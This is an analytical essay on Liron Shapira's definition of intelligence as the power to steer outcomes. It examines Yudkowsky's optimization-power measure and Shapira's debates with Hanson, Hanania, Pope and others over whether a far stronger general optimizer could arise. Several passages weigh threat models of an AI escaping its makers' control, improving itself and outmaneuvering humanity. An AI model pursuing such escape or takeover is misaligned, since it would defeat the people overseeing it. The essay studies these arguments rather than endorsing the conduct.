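# Liron Shapira's definition of intelligence as the power to steer outcomes

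## The definition and its source in Yudkowsky's work

Liron Shapira is a technology entrepreneur who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast he started in 2024 about whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. He defines intelligence as optimization power, or the ability to choose actions now that bring about a narrow set of outcomes later. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 interview, he put the chance of AI doom by 2050 at about 50%. Doom here means that humanity permanently loses more than 99% of the value its future could have held.

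Much of Shapira's case depends on this definition. Critics often tell him that "superintelligence" has no clear meaning, and he answers that it means a system that steers outcomes far better than humans do across practically all domains. He took the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose blog posts he began reading as a student in 2007, and he openly acknowledges the influence. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, an October 2023 debate with the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope, he said he sometimes calls himself a "stochastic parrot" for Yudkowsky's writings, a term critics use for language models that only repeat patterns from their training text.

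### Shapira's wordings

In the Pope debate, Shapira described a superintelligence as "a general optimizer where I can input any goal", which then works backward from the goal to an action in the physical universe. He uses the term goal-completeness for the ability to accept any goal. Later in the debate he described this as a search problem, in which the optimizer is given a goal and looks for actions that are likely to cause it.

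Two months later, in an interview he has since republished as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, he described the ideal case, a "perfect goal-to-action mapper", with two theoretical constructs in mind. The outcome pump is an imaginary device that identifies the action most likely to get you the outcome you want. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that draws perfect conclusions from its evidence and picks the action with the best predicted effect. No real computer could run AIXI, but Shapira uses it to mark the top of a scale on which humans rank far lower. By the following April the label was settled enough that *Liron Shapira on Superintelligence Goals* (2024), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, opened with a chapter titled "Intelligence as optimization-power".

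Shapira gives his fullest version of the definition in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, a recorded discussion with a journalist and her readers. He notes that tigers are stronger and faster than people, yet people keep tigers in zoos. He attributes this to "outcome steering" rather than consciousness or emotion. Someone who wants a profit or a building can "chain backwards from the outcome" to something to do today. Chess engines already do this better than people in chess, but he says humans still lead in the physical universe, which allows far more moves and outcomes. The phrase "outcome steering" also lets him avoid arguing over what "intelligence" means.

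None of these wordings requires consciousness, understanding or resemblance to a human being. They define intelligence only by what a system can bring about. They don't use IQ either, although Shapira does when he talks quickly. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, from 2026, he said one could describe a superintelligence as having "thousands of IQ points". IQ scores rank people against other people, so no test could return such a number. The remark is best read as a figure of speech for a very large gap in optimization power.

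### Yudkowsky's measure

Shapira's informal wordings are based on a formula that Yudkowsky set out in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Yudkowsky starts with the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost every way of arranging those atoms gives something that isn't a car, and almost every way of rearranging just the parts of the air conditioner gives a car without working air conditioning. The Corolla's designers therefore hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible arrangements. The car is heavily optimized, though not optimal, since better cars are possible.

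To turn this into a number, Yudkowsky needs a preference ordering, meaning a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best for the agent or process in question. He also needs a measure over outcomes, which is a rule for how much each outcome weighs; where the outcomes are finite in number, simple counting will do. Then:

1. Note the outcome that the process achieved.
2. Count all the outcomes that rank at least as high, including that one.
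3. Divide by the total number of possible outcomes.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of the result.

Written out:

optimization power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes of equal weight, and an agent gets its fourth favourite. Four outcomes are at least that good, which is 4/1,024, or 1/256, of the total. Each bit of optimization halves this share, and it takes eight halvings to get from all the outcomes down to 1/256, so the agent has exerted 8 bits. The maximum here is 10 bits, for the single best outcome. A one-in-a-million result is about 20 bits. Yudkowsky uses this logarithmic scale because the raw improbabilities soon become unmanageable. For example, you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

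The example relies on an unstated assumption that all 1,024 outcomes were equally likely without the agent. Suppose instead that one of the top four would have happened half the time anyway. The share of probability at or above the agent's result is then 1/2, and the score falls from 8 bits to 1, even though the agent did the same thing and got the same result. The score therefore depends on what we believe would have happened without the agent.

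In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes the score as how surprised you would be by the event if you thought no optimization process was around, and he says that the measure over outcomes should describe the "unoptimized probabilities". Counting outcomes equally is then the special case in which every outcome is equally likely without optimization. He also thinks that people shift the baseline without noticing. A solution that comes easily to a human seems probable to that human, so it earns little credit, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He thinks this is one reason people kept saying that AI had made no progress, because they were scoring machines against what any person finds obvious. He would score them against random noise.

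### Dividing by resources

A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if you ignore the number of tries, the time and the materials, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Checking all 1,024 outcomes and keeping the best gives 10 bits of optimization without any cleverness. Yudkowsky had already answered this in the post by measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. He had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that programmers count lines of code as lines produced when they should count them as lines spent.

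He doesn't fix a unit, but counting tries shows how the division works. Blind guessing needs about a million tries to hit a one-in-a-million target, or roughly 0.00002 bits per try. A method that hits it in a hundred tries gets 0.2 bits per try, about ten thousand times as much. Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning to call evolution stupid by human standards, even though no engineer in 2008 could build a butterfly. Evolution used a planet's worth of organisms and billions of years, while engineers work with vastly less.

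Yudkowsky adds one more condition and defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". When a reader asked how his measure differed from wealth or power, which also let people achieve unlikely things, he replied that he did not equate intelligence with some number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

Shapira keeps "cross-domain" and usually drops "efficient". In the Berlinski discussion, for example, he says that an engineer designing an outcome-steering engine could replace the brain's twenty watts with twenty megawatts, a million times the power. He plainly means that the machine would be smarter. But if you divide by energy, as Yudkowsky's ratio allows, the machine would have to exert a million times as many bits as a brain just to match it, an absurd requirement because bits are logarithms. On Shapira's usage, evolution should also count as highly intelligent, a verdict Yudkowsky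 introduced the division to avoid.

Shapira seems right, though, to leave out the division in an argument about danger, because losing to a stronger optimizer is just as bad if it used a lot of electricity. Yudkowsky says in *Optimization* that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is enough to discuss an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He writes that if such a machine wipes out humanity, "you are still dead", even if you call it mechanical and "not really intelligent".

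### Prediction and steering

Seventeen years later, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares used different terms. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles share almost nothing inside, but people call them all engines because they turn other kinds of energy into motion. Likewise, an intelligence is anything that does the work of intelligence, which consists of predicting what will happen and steering toward a chosen result. They tell readers not to think of book smarts, consciousness or "human-ishness".

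They separate the two parts because only prediction has an objective score. Forecasters assign probabilities to possible outcomes, and one can grade them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the score were simply proportional to that probability, someone who believed a thing 80% likely would do best by claiming 100%, whereas under the logarithmic score they do best by reporting 80%. Minds that start from the same information and get better at predicting therefore drift toward the same predictions. Steering has a free parameter, the destination, so equal skill gives no reason to expect shared goals. Two generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, may be equally skilled.

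The 2008 formula already had that free parameter, as the preference ordering that you must supply before you can calculate anything. The newer wording treats prediction as a separate ability with its own test. Shapira's wording includes it in steering, since working back from an outcome to an action requires some model of what actions lead to. The two accounts might disagree about the stock market. Yudkowsky and Soares say it predicts company share prices better than almost any individual, but it hardly steers toward anything, so it would rate low on Shapira's definition. The accounts are closer on predicting the physical world, because doing that well requires steering, such as designing experiments, building apparatus and changing plans halfway through.

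### Objections to the measure

Critics have examined the 2008 formula for years, mostly in blog posts and comments. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) opens with the objection that bits measure how hard a result is to find, not how good it is, so an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better is nothing to fear. A commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level and a hundred more will hardly help. The reply is correct, but it makes it harder to argue from optimization power to danger, because more power means more effect only where the domain leaves room for improvement. A reader of the original 2008 post had made a related point about games, that intelligence doesn't help at fair roulette, helps a little at blackjack,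 and helps a great deal at chess, and Shapira has to hold that the physical world is more like chess.

Another commenter in 2012 compared two tasks. The first is to find the number that gives a required sum when added to a known number, which takes a single subtraction. The second is to find the combination of true and false values that makes a long logical expression true, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. If both tasks are set up so that a random guess succeeds once in a million tries, the formula gives 20 bits to a pocket calculator and 20 bits to a machine that could solve a vast range of hard problems. Comparing their success over many tasks could distinguish them, which is a reason to take the "cross-domain" condition seriously.

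The baseline has caused the most trouble. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces counting with a default probability distribution, a stated belief about what would happen if the agent did nothing or did some standard thing. A score of two bits then means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four. This fixes the 1,024-outcome example, but somebody still has to supply the distribution. A commenter on the post imagined two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the formula assigns vastly more optimization power to pressing the first. The score also depends on the agent's surroundings, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. One can build the surroundings into the default distribution, but the commenter replied that working out the correct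 default is "the entire problem", since it amounts to knowing in advance which things are hard.

The same post tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose an agent gets the second best of three outcomes. Yudkowsky's formula gives about 0.58 bits whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Utilities, which are numbers for how much an agent values each outcome, should help, but they have no natural zero or unit, so a sound measure must not change when someone shifts or rescales them. Measuring every utility from the worst outcome meets this requirement, but then adding an imaginary catastrophe that has no chance of happening can bring the agent's score arbitrarily close to zero. An alternative based on work by the alignment researcher John Wentworth fails because rescaling the utilities changes the number of bits. The post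 ends without recommending a measure. Commenters in 2012 had pointed to a different approach, which scores an agent by its average reward across environments that random programs generate. This covers many domains at once, but nobody can compute it exactly, and it too needs a prior weighting of the environments.

Applying the definition requires a way to tell what a process prefers, because any behaviour can be described as perfect optimization if you have enough freedom to invent preferences. A commenter in 2012 noted that a search over all possible goals would conclude that everyone wants the laws of physics to hold and is succeeding completely. In Yudkowsky's test, you use some of your evidence to infer what the process wants and some to infer how strong an optimizer it is. Together, these must then predict further events well enough to justify the added complexity. A coin that always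 lands heads fails the test, because "it wants to land heads" predicts no more than "it always lands heads".

Most of this matters little for Shapira's informal use, because he never calculates bits. He compares agents with incompatible goals in the same environment, such as a person and a chess engine playing each other. One of the 2012 commenters suggested measuring optimizers this way, by putting several in a room and seeing which goal state the room ends up in. The optimizers then share a baseline, and the choice of units no longer matters. But the suggestion requires a stable ranking, in which a much stronger optimizer nearly always wins, whatever the contest. No definition can guarantee that, because it is a claim about the world.

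The baseline problem does apply to Shapira when he attributes a success to someone's brain, because crediting the whole result to one individual leaves everyone else's work out of the baseline. A reader of *Optimization* observed that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but perhaps only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was why he spoke of "optimization processes" and not just optimizers, since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science.

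### Predicting the win without the moves

Shapira also takes from Yudkowsky an answer to people who say that nobody can know anything about what a superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky's example in 2008 was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its opponent can't predict its moves, and a player who could would be as strong as the machine. But anyone who believes that Deep Blue is trying to win, and that it is much better at winning than its opponent, can confidently predict that the final position will be one of the many that count as a win for it. With billiards, by contrast, you normally have to follow every collision to predict where the balls will stop. Yudkowsky's rule is that it helps to call something an optimizer when its goal is a better guide to the result than its inner workings are.

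Shapira used the argument against Lumpenspace, the pseudonymous accelerationist in the 2026 debate, who had said that the whole point of superintelligence is that we can't predict how it thinks. Shapira answered that one can still model it as "an agent that's going to win at chess". Lumpenspace asked whether a mouse should therefore model a human as an agent that is going to win at taking cheese, and called the idea "kind of stupid".

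It is a good objection. Everyone knows from the rules of chess what the engine is trying to achieve, but the mouse doesn't know what the human wants. It assumes the human wants what it wants, so its prediction is worthless even if it is right about the human's strength. Shapira conceded that cheese isn't humanity's goal and made a weaker prediction, that mice able to reason a little would expect to lose land once humans moved in, because land is useful for so many purposes. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2008. If you found alien machinery with superconducting cables, you could tell that something had solved the problem of moving electricity extremely well without knowing what the electricity was for.

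The weaker prediction may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence alone. It also requires the premise that agents with very different goals will mostly want the same resources. In chess, knowing a player's goal and strength is enough to predict the result. When nobody knows a system's goal, you can infer from its optimization power only that it will probably get what it wants, and you need another argument to establish what everyone else will lose as a result.

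## Is intelligence one ability? The debates with Robin Hanson and Richard Hanania

Shapira expects a superintelligence to beat people in practically every domain. That is much more plausible if success in all of them depends mostly on one ability than if each domain needs its own collection of skills. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, takes the second view. He argued about it with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and debated Shapira for two hours in 2024.

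Whether intelligence is one ability affects estimates of how likely AI doom is. Hanson puts the chance below 1% because the scenario requires seven separate things: a weak system must improve itself enormously, people must fail to stop it, it must become good at many things, it must have goals and act on them, it must escape its makers' control, its values must end up different from theirs, and no other AI can stand in its way. Shapira points out that seven independent coin flips all come up heads less than 1% of the time, but he denies that these seven conditions are independent. If a large enough gain in one general ability guaranteed that the system would gain broad skills, escape its makers' control and defeat rival AIs, only four flips would be left, and the chance would be about 6%.

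### Hanson's missing knob

Hanson had raised this doubt before the debate, in his 2011 essay "The Betterness Explosion", which Hanania reads aloud from in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a March 2023 interview. In the essay, someone discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organized, and to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds of this, the person builds a better business or army and ends up ruling the world, so we had better hope that the discoverer is nice. The joke works because a better haircut and a better army have nothing in common that anyone could increase. Hanson thinks that stories about runaway AI make the same mistake by using the word "intelligence" as if it named a single thing that could be increased.

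He explained the point to Hanania by distinguishing two kinds of abstraction. Some name a thing in the world that you can adjust, while others, such as how nice the world is, only sum up what we want and have no "knob" to turn. He doesn't say that intelligence is meaningless. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and he allows that a faster or bigger brain might be the cause. But when people call Walmart intelligent, he takes them to mean that it has the people and resources to do many things. This is much like calling a country rich, since nobody can make a country rich by directly adjusting its richness.

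Hanson bases this on a view he credits to the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, that most useful knowledge is specific, even though general knowledge applies more widely. To run a coal plant, for example, you need some thermodynamics, but you also need to know where the pipes come in and which employees are reliable. So in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he describes intelligence as a large set of tools, none of them fully general. A mind built like this would improve through many small advances, as industry does.

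The parody by itself shows only that a shared word doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism. Mental tasks might still share one. A reader of the essay objected at the time that making a better cup of tea and making a better planet obviously have no common mechanism, but many kinds of thinking could well have one. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Hanson's evidence on it comes mostly from human history.

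### Culture and brains

Shapira began the debate's main argument with a history of optimization in which the great events are natural selection, human brains and, soon, artificial general intelligence. He put writing and science one level down, as improvements to how brains work, and inventions such as the light bulb below that. Hanson was willing to talk in terms of optimization, but he wanted culture on the top level. He said humans have had their brains for about half a million years and stood apart because those brains could support culture, by which he means collecting and spreading innovations. He thinks spreading innovations usually matters more than inventing them.

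The timing supports Hanson's view, because farming and industry each made the human economy grow much faster, and Shapira himself treats the brain as constant across those changes. The AI-policy researcher Luke Muehlhauser quotes a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which Hanson makes the stronger claim that the difference between humans and other primates at first only allowed faster innovation and didn't directly improve performance.

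Shapira answers that culture is "multiple brains passing notes". Each idea still has to occur to somebody and make sense to somebody, and that happens inside one head. He is confident that apes with better brains would develop a better ape culture, and then economic growth.

Both of them are right about different comparisons. A Stone Age forager and a modern engineer have much the same brain, so culture must explain most of the difference in what they can do. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has plenty of culture around it and still doesn't learn algebra, so there the brain must explain the difference. Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section on how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to credit to brains and how much to culture. But no division can be exact if each factor depends on the other, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's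 area comes from its width. For AI, the useful question is what would happen if somebody greatly improved the brain and gave it all existing culture.

Shapira asked whether an ape could become a scientist if it grew up wearing a virtual-reality headset, surrounded by an enlightened ape civilization. Hanson said the headset wouldn't be enough, because an ape also needs the capacity for culture, which means attending to what others do, working out what is worth copying, and copying it successfully. Shapira replied in his later analysis that monkeys are famous for copying and that an ape that copied physicists perfectly still wouldn't discover relativity.

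The remark about monkeys is unfair, because Hanson's definition requires more than mimicry. The learner must also work out what is worth copying, and this requirement, which Shapira skips over, helps his case most. A person learning from a toolmaker has to understand what the toolmaker is trying to do and which movements contribute to it, which takes a fair amount of general reasoning in the learner's own head. Hanson also said that large brains were probably an advantage because they allowed "more clever analysis" of social situations. Shapira asks why the same analysis couldn't design a better tool, and there is no obvious answer in Hanson's account. His account requires some general ability inside single brains, even if culture then multiplied the effects.

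On how far that ability could go, Shapira notes that human brains are unusually large for our bodies and seem to have stopped growing because a bigger head wouldn't fit through the mother's pelvis. He infers that increases in brain size were still bringing good returns when growth stopped. Hanson agreed that a brain eight times the size would have more capacity, but he didn't think this was among the most promising ways to improve a human. He told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and primate brains would influence his view. Shapira's evidence is about size, so it isn't the kind Hanson described.

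### Einstein, AlphaZero and the word "innovation"

Shapira's favourite example of what one brain can do is Albert Einstein, who produced special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915. He finds it odd to describe this as a culture accumulating innovations, and calls Einstein "a one-man optimization accumulator". Other physicists had read the same journals, so something about Einstein himself must explain why he found the theories first. But he started from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and for general relativity he needed a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had worked out decades earlier. The same brain in the year 1000 would have discovered neither theory. Shapira adds that Einstein is now dead and other brains have had to continue his work, but they can do so only because he published it. The example shows that individual ability makes a large difference at the frontier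 of a culture's knowledge, but not what that ability could do alone.

AlphaZero is better evidence because it learned chess without human culture. DeepMind gave it only the rules, and it became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Shapira imagines someone in 1970 arguing that people play chess well because they write books of openings and study each other's games, and that a machine without such a tradition would never keep up. AlphaZero's success shows that expert skill doesn't always need a community that collects and spreads discoveries.

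Chess is an unusually easy place to do without culture, however. The rules are complete, a computer can play millions of games at almost no cost, and every game ends with a clear result. Hanson had made this point to AI Impacts about AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, saying that experienced researchers admire it and then list the simplifying assumptions that made the problem easier. Few problems in medicine or politics come with a perfect simulator. Shapira's example of a system that learned without culture is therefore narrow. The language models he cites for their breadth learned first from human culture, in the form of more writing than any person could absorb.

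Shapira has another argument that accepts Hanson's premises and doesn't require intelligence to be one thing. Hanson's premises are that growth depends on invention and diffusion, and that diffusion matters more. In an AI with more computing power and better algorithms than all of humanity, a discovery in one part would reach every other part in under a millisecond. Diffusion, the slower half of Hanson's process, would then take almost no time.

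This seems to me the most serious of Shapira's replies, since Hanson can't dismiss it by rejecting the definition.

Instant copying spreads existing insights but doesn't produce new ones. Hanson told AI Impacts that big ideas usually need many smaller, matching insights before they work, and that people often find those by building and testing things.

Shapira also objects to the word "innovation". If it means whatever helps the economy grow, explaining growth by innovation is circular. If it means knowledge that lets you do things better, he thinks it is a vague way of describing optimization. He proposes defining an innovation as a new thing that increases your ability to hit narrow targets in the future.

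Hanson could accept that definition and keep his whole theory. A steam engine, a crop rotation and a filing system all help people hit targets, but it doesn't follow that they came from one source or that improving one thing would improve them all. The reply only renames what Hanson describes. It does show that his account needs something very like optimization power, so he can't call the idea empty, but he hadn't done so. When Shapira said that optimization power could be separated from everything else and scaled up, as engineers had done with the speed of transport, Hanson asked why it wasn't "just a summary of our overall capacities", a question that a definition can't answer.

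The same difficulty arises in Hanson's remarks about companies. He says that corporations are already superintelligent in an important sense, since they are far better than any one customer at marketing and product design. Shapira concedes that they are "mildly superintelligent" but says that their employees' brains limit them. He may well be right about that limit, but a company has no single engine of intelligence, and by his own definition it is still a stronger optimizer than a person. The definition therefore fits Hanson's picture of the world as well as Shapira's.

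### Breadth and depth, or jobs

Shapira and Hanson also measure AI progress differently. Shapira tracks the breadth and depth of optimization, meaning how many domains AI has entered and how strong it is in each. His example of depth in 2024 was Waymo's self-driving cars, which he believed were about ten times safer than human drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. His example of breadth was language models, which could take any question in English and connect subjects that earlier programs had kept apart. Hanson tracks the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people. He said it was "not at all crazy" to think that humans would still be better at some jobs in 2100.

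By Shapira's account, Hanson expects something to cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 15 years to two months. But he expects the world to speed up together, over perhaps five years, and he thinks job and growth figures would show it happening.

Breadth and depth are harder to turn into a number than Shapira suggests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence almost as he does, as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. Yet they deny that it forms a single scale, because there are countless goals and environments and no principled way to weight them. Three imaginary systems show the problem:

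| System | Chess | Driving | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 21 | 21 | 16 |

With equal weights, A beats B by 45 to 35. If persuasion counts three times as much, B beats A by 65 to 55. Yudkowsky's "cross-domain" condition also leaves the choice of weights open. C beats both whatever the weights, because it is ahead in every column. Shapira's definition of superintelligence requires only this kind of lead over humans, so he can use the word without a single scale. But he needs more to support his claim that intelligence is one dimension that can rise quickly inside one mind, because there he is predicting that the scores in different columns will rise and fall together.

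Hanson's yardstick already weights tasks by wages, which show how much people will pay for each one. But those weights measure economic value, and a skill can be dangerous even if few people are paid to use it. Changes in employment also lag behind changes in what computers can do. Hanson told AI Impacts that researchers in surveys put the date when most people would lose their jobs about twice as far away as the date when computers could do almost everything. He took this as a sign that the researchers were inconsistent, because employers would surely use the cheaper option. The gap could equally be a reasonable guess about how long employers would take to switch to computers.

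Shapira illustrates the danger of a late warning with tigers. A tiger that noticed the Industrial Revolution would have had decades to respond, but tigers adapt through their genes, which takes hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson answered that other animals had no way to monitor threats or coordinate against them. That difference is real, so the comparison can't settle the matter alone. If the acceleration takes five years, governments might act on the job figures. If it takes one year, as Shapira thinks possible, they would probably have only the previous year's figures. Shapira's measure is a better warning sign, even without a unit, because a system must be able to do a job before it can replace anyone.

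### Hanania, Pinker and the single scale

Hanania, who runs the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, came on Doom Debates himself in June 2025. The episode, *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, includes a chapter of nearly sixteen minutes on intelligence as optimization power. Later chapters cover diminishing returns to intelligence and the possibility that "we're mistaken about the nature of intelligence". Hanania had been discussing both subjects in his newsletter since 2023.

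Diminishing returns would be a problem for Shapira even if intelligence were one ability, since each further gain might achieve less than the one before. In the 2023 interview, Hanson made an economic version of this argument to Hanania: investors already put money wherever improvement is cheapest, so an extra dollar earns about the same everywhere, and a fund that bought shares in the smartest companies wouldn't beat the market. But we would expect the fund not to beat the market even if intelligence were extremely valuable, because the share prices of smart companies would already reflect its value. Equal returns on the next dollar are also weak evidence of what a very large jump in ability would achieve, because nobody has yet been able to buy one.

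The other doubt is whether intelligence falls on a single scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania suggests that the old debate over *g* has misled people. He thinks some objections to *g* are ridiculous, but that arguing against them may have primed people to imagine a single scale running from animals through humans to machines. Shapira uses such a scale when he talks of "thousands of IQ points".

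His correspondent was the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker dates his public scepticism about AI doom to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026, he put his objection to the scale in an open letter to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks the danger is serious. According to Pinker, believers in doom treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines, and finally to perfect omniscience. He says that any real intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

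Shapira puts AIXI at the top of his scale, but his argument requires only a system far better than humans, not an omniscient one. Such a system would still have to run experiments, and designing good ones is part of steering. Pinker's point about mechanisms is a more fundamental objection, because if every system is a bundle of separate skills, progress in some of them is no reason to expect progress in the rest.

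Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument requires nothing more philosophical than expecting this to continue. He adds that psychologists have found something like *g* in rats, primates and birds. Among AI models, too, the best translators are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

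A comparison across generations is weak evidence by itself. Cars in 2020 were faster, safer and more comfortable than cars in 1920 because engineers worked on each of these qualities. This is the kind of progress Hanson describes, and a car has no betterness knob. It is stronger evidence if developers enlarge a model, train it longer and find that it has improved at tasks they never worked on, because they have then turned something that behaves much like a knob.

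Hanson could still say that a larger model has absorbed more culture, and that may explain much of its ability to translate and write sonnets. This explanation is less convincing for another of Alexander's examples, the internal OpenAI model that recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The model could draw on a long mathematical tradition, as Einstein did, but it had no solution to copy.

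## Could a far stronger general optimizer exist? The debates with Quintin Pope and Lumpenspace

A definition can be clear even if nothing fits it. "The largest prime number" is easy to understand, but Euclid proved that there isn't one. Shapira's general optimizer, which takes any goal and works back from it to an action, might also be impossible, or possible but out of reach. Quintin Pope pressed this point in his October 2023 debate with Shapira, and the writer known as Lumpenspace raised it in a different way in 2026.

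Pope, then a fifth-year doctoral student at Oregon State University, thought researchers had basically solved the problem of getting AI to do what people want. He put the chance of doom at 4% in the debate. *The conscience of AI*, the university's profile of him, gives a figure of less than 1% for "pure AI doom".

### Data and reasoning

Pope mainly argues that a learning system becomes good at something only if it gets data that separates good performance from bad. An AI that writes moving poetry, for example, must have learned from poems that people labelled good or bad, or tried its own poems on people to see which made them cry. Pope therefore doubts that an AI's abilities could spread far beyond the subjects that supply such data.

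Shapira asked Pope what he expected from AI by 2028. Pope predicted something like the best programmer in every language at once, working very fast and cheaply. He didn't expect AI to pass Shapira's test of cloning a strawberry cell by cell, because there was so little data or theory on how to do it. The programming forecast has held up well. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on its coding tasks.

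Shapira thinks human brains run something more general than Pope allows. He said there are only a few correct ways to reason, so any training that works must build one of them, and a good enough reasoner can then move into "uncharted territory". Pope replied that models learn reasoning from examples of reasoning, and that the examples determine which subjects they reason about well. He said even Einstein had to know what physical laws tend to look like before he could find a new one. Shapira thought a pamphlet of physical intuitions would have been enough for Einstein.

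These views are hard to test against each other because almost every discovery resembles something earlier, and Shapira complained that Pope could always find some data to connect an insight to. AI has since provided better test cases than Einstein. In *Anthropic's New Hire Should Worry*, a May 2026 livestream, Shapira covered OpenAI's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model's training data can't have contained the answer, because nobody had found it. If the model found it by combining familiar patterns of reasoning, as Pope could argue, then training data limits an optimizer much less than he suggested. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because anyone with the right training can check a proof line by line.

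### Getting to the Moon

A million years ago, fish were good at swimming and beavers at building dams, because natural selection had trained each species on its own task. Shapira imagines Pope looking at this evidence back then and dismissing the idea that a species would one day go to the Moon, since there is no air in space. Yet humans reached orbit without generations of astronauts evolving by trial and error, the way beavers had evolved to build better dams. Shapira concludes that evolution had produced a general goal-to-action mapper, and he expects AI training to produce another.

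Pope said he wouldn't have made that mistake. He would have noticed that animal learning is enormously wasteful, because most of what a beaver learns disappears when it dies. A species that could pass on its learning would improve far faster than evolution could improve it. Pope could therefore have predicted the human leap without believing that every learning process eventually makes one, and he sees no reason in human history to expect a similar leap from AI.

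This resembles Hanson's argument about culture and has the same gap, since somebody still had to work out the parts of rocketry that no textbook covered. Shapira called the appeal to textbooks the weakest part of Pope's case. Pope agreed and said there was "some mysterious stuff going on" in how far logical reasoning can take a system beyond its training data.

Shapira overstates his case when he says that humans reasoned their way into outer space and then "purely relied on our wits". NASA landed robotic Surveyor probes on the Moon before it sent people, partly to find out whether the surface would hold a spacecraft. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. The engineers needed data, as Pope would expect, but they also worked out which data they needed and collected it. An AI that could do the same wouldn't be held back by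 a fixed training set.

The two men came close to this point when they discussed MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games without knowing the rules in advance. Shapira said it had no training data. Pope answered that its games against itself were its data. He was right about the training method, which makes a program more likely to repeat moves that scored well. But MuZero, like AlphaZero, could produce those games without human players only because games have a clear score.

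### Existence and reach

Shapira then asked whether "algorithm space", the set of all possible programs, contains one that could take a goal and outmaneuver the human race from inside a data center. Pope replied, "Obviously it does." He thought the right pattern of bits on the drives of a leading data center would probably be enough.

This concession is smaller than it sounds, because algorithm space contains every possible program, just as the possible arrangements of a car's atoms include every car that could be made from them. By Yudkowsky's measure, finding one particular one-gigabyte program takes 8 billion bits of optimization. Many different programs might work, which would lower the figure, but blind guessing would still never find one, so the search needs some sign that it is getting closer.

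Shapira thinks a far stronger general optimizer will exist. He calls the region of general optimizers a "basin of attraction", like a valley that a ball rolls into from any nearby slope. A system that pursues goals fairly well can pursue them better by improving itself, and each improvement increases the incentive to make another. He thinks it matters little whether a large lab starts this process or one terrorist does by modifying open-source code. In his December 2023 interview, Shapira said the algorithms behind intelligence probably aren't complicated, because evolution got from the brains of other apes to human brains in a few steps and with relatively little genetic information.

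Pope thought it would be very hard to get into such a basin, and that a system inside it might even be less capable than the alternatives. One of his reasons was about planning by argmax, where a program scores every option and picks the highest, much as a chess engine does. A planner for the physical world might compare 10²⁰ courses of action, and its scoring rule would have to be reliable across all of them. If the rule wrongly gave the highest score to one plan in a billion, the search would have a hundred billion bad plans to choose from. Pope thinks developers are moving toward networks that imitate successful sequences of actions, which he considers safer. His argument counts against one design but doesn't limit how capable the others could become. He also told Shapira that language models would scale to superintelligence as he understood the word.

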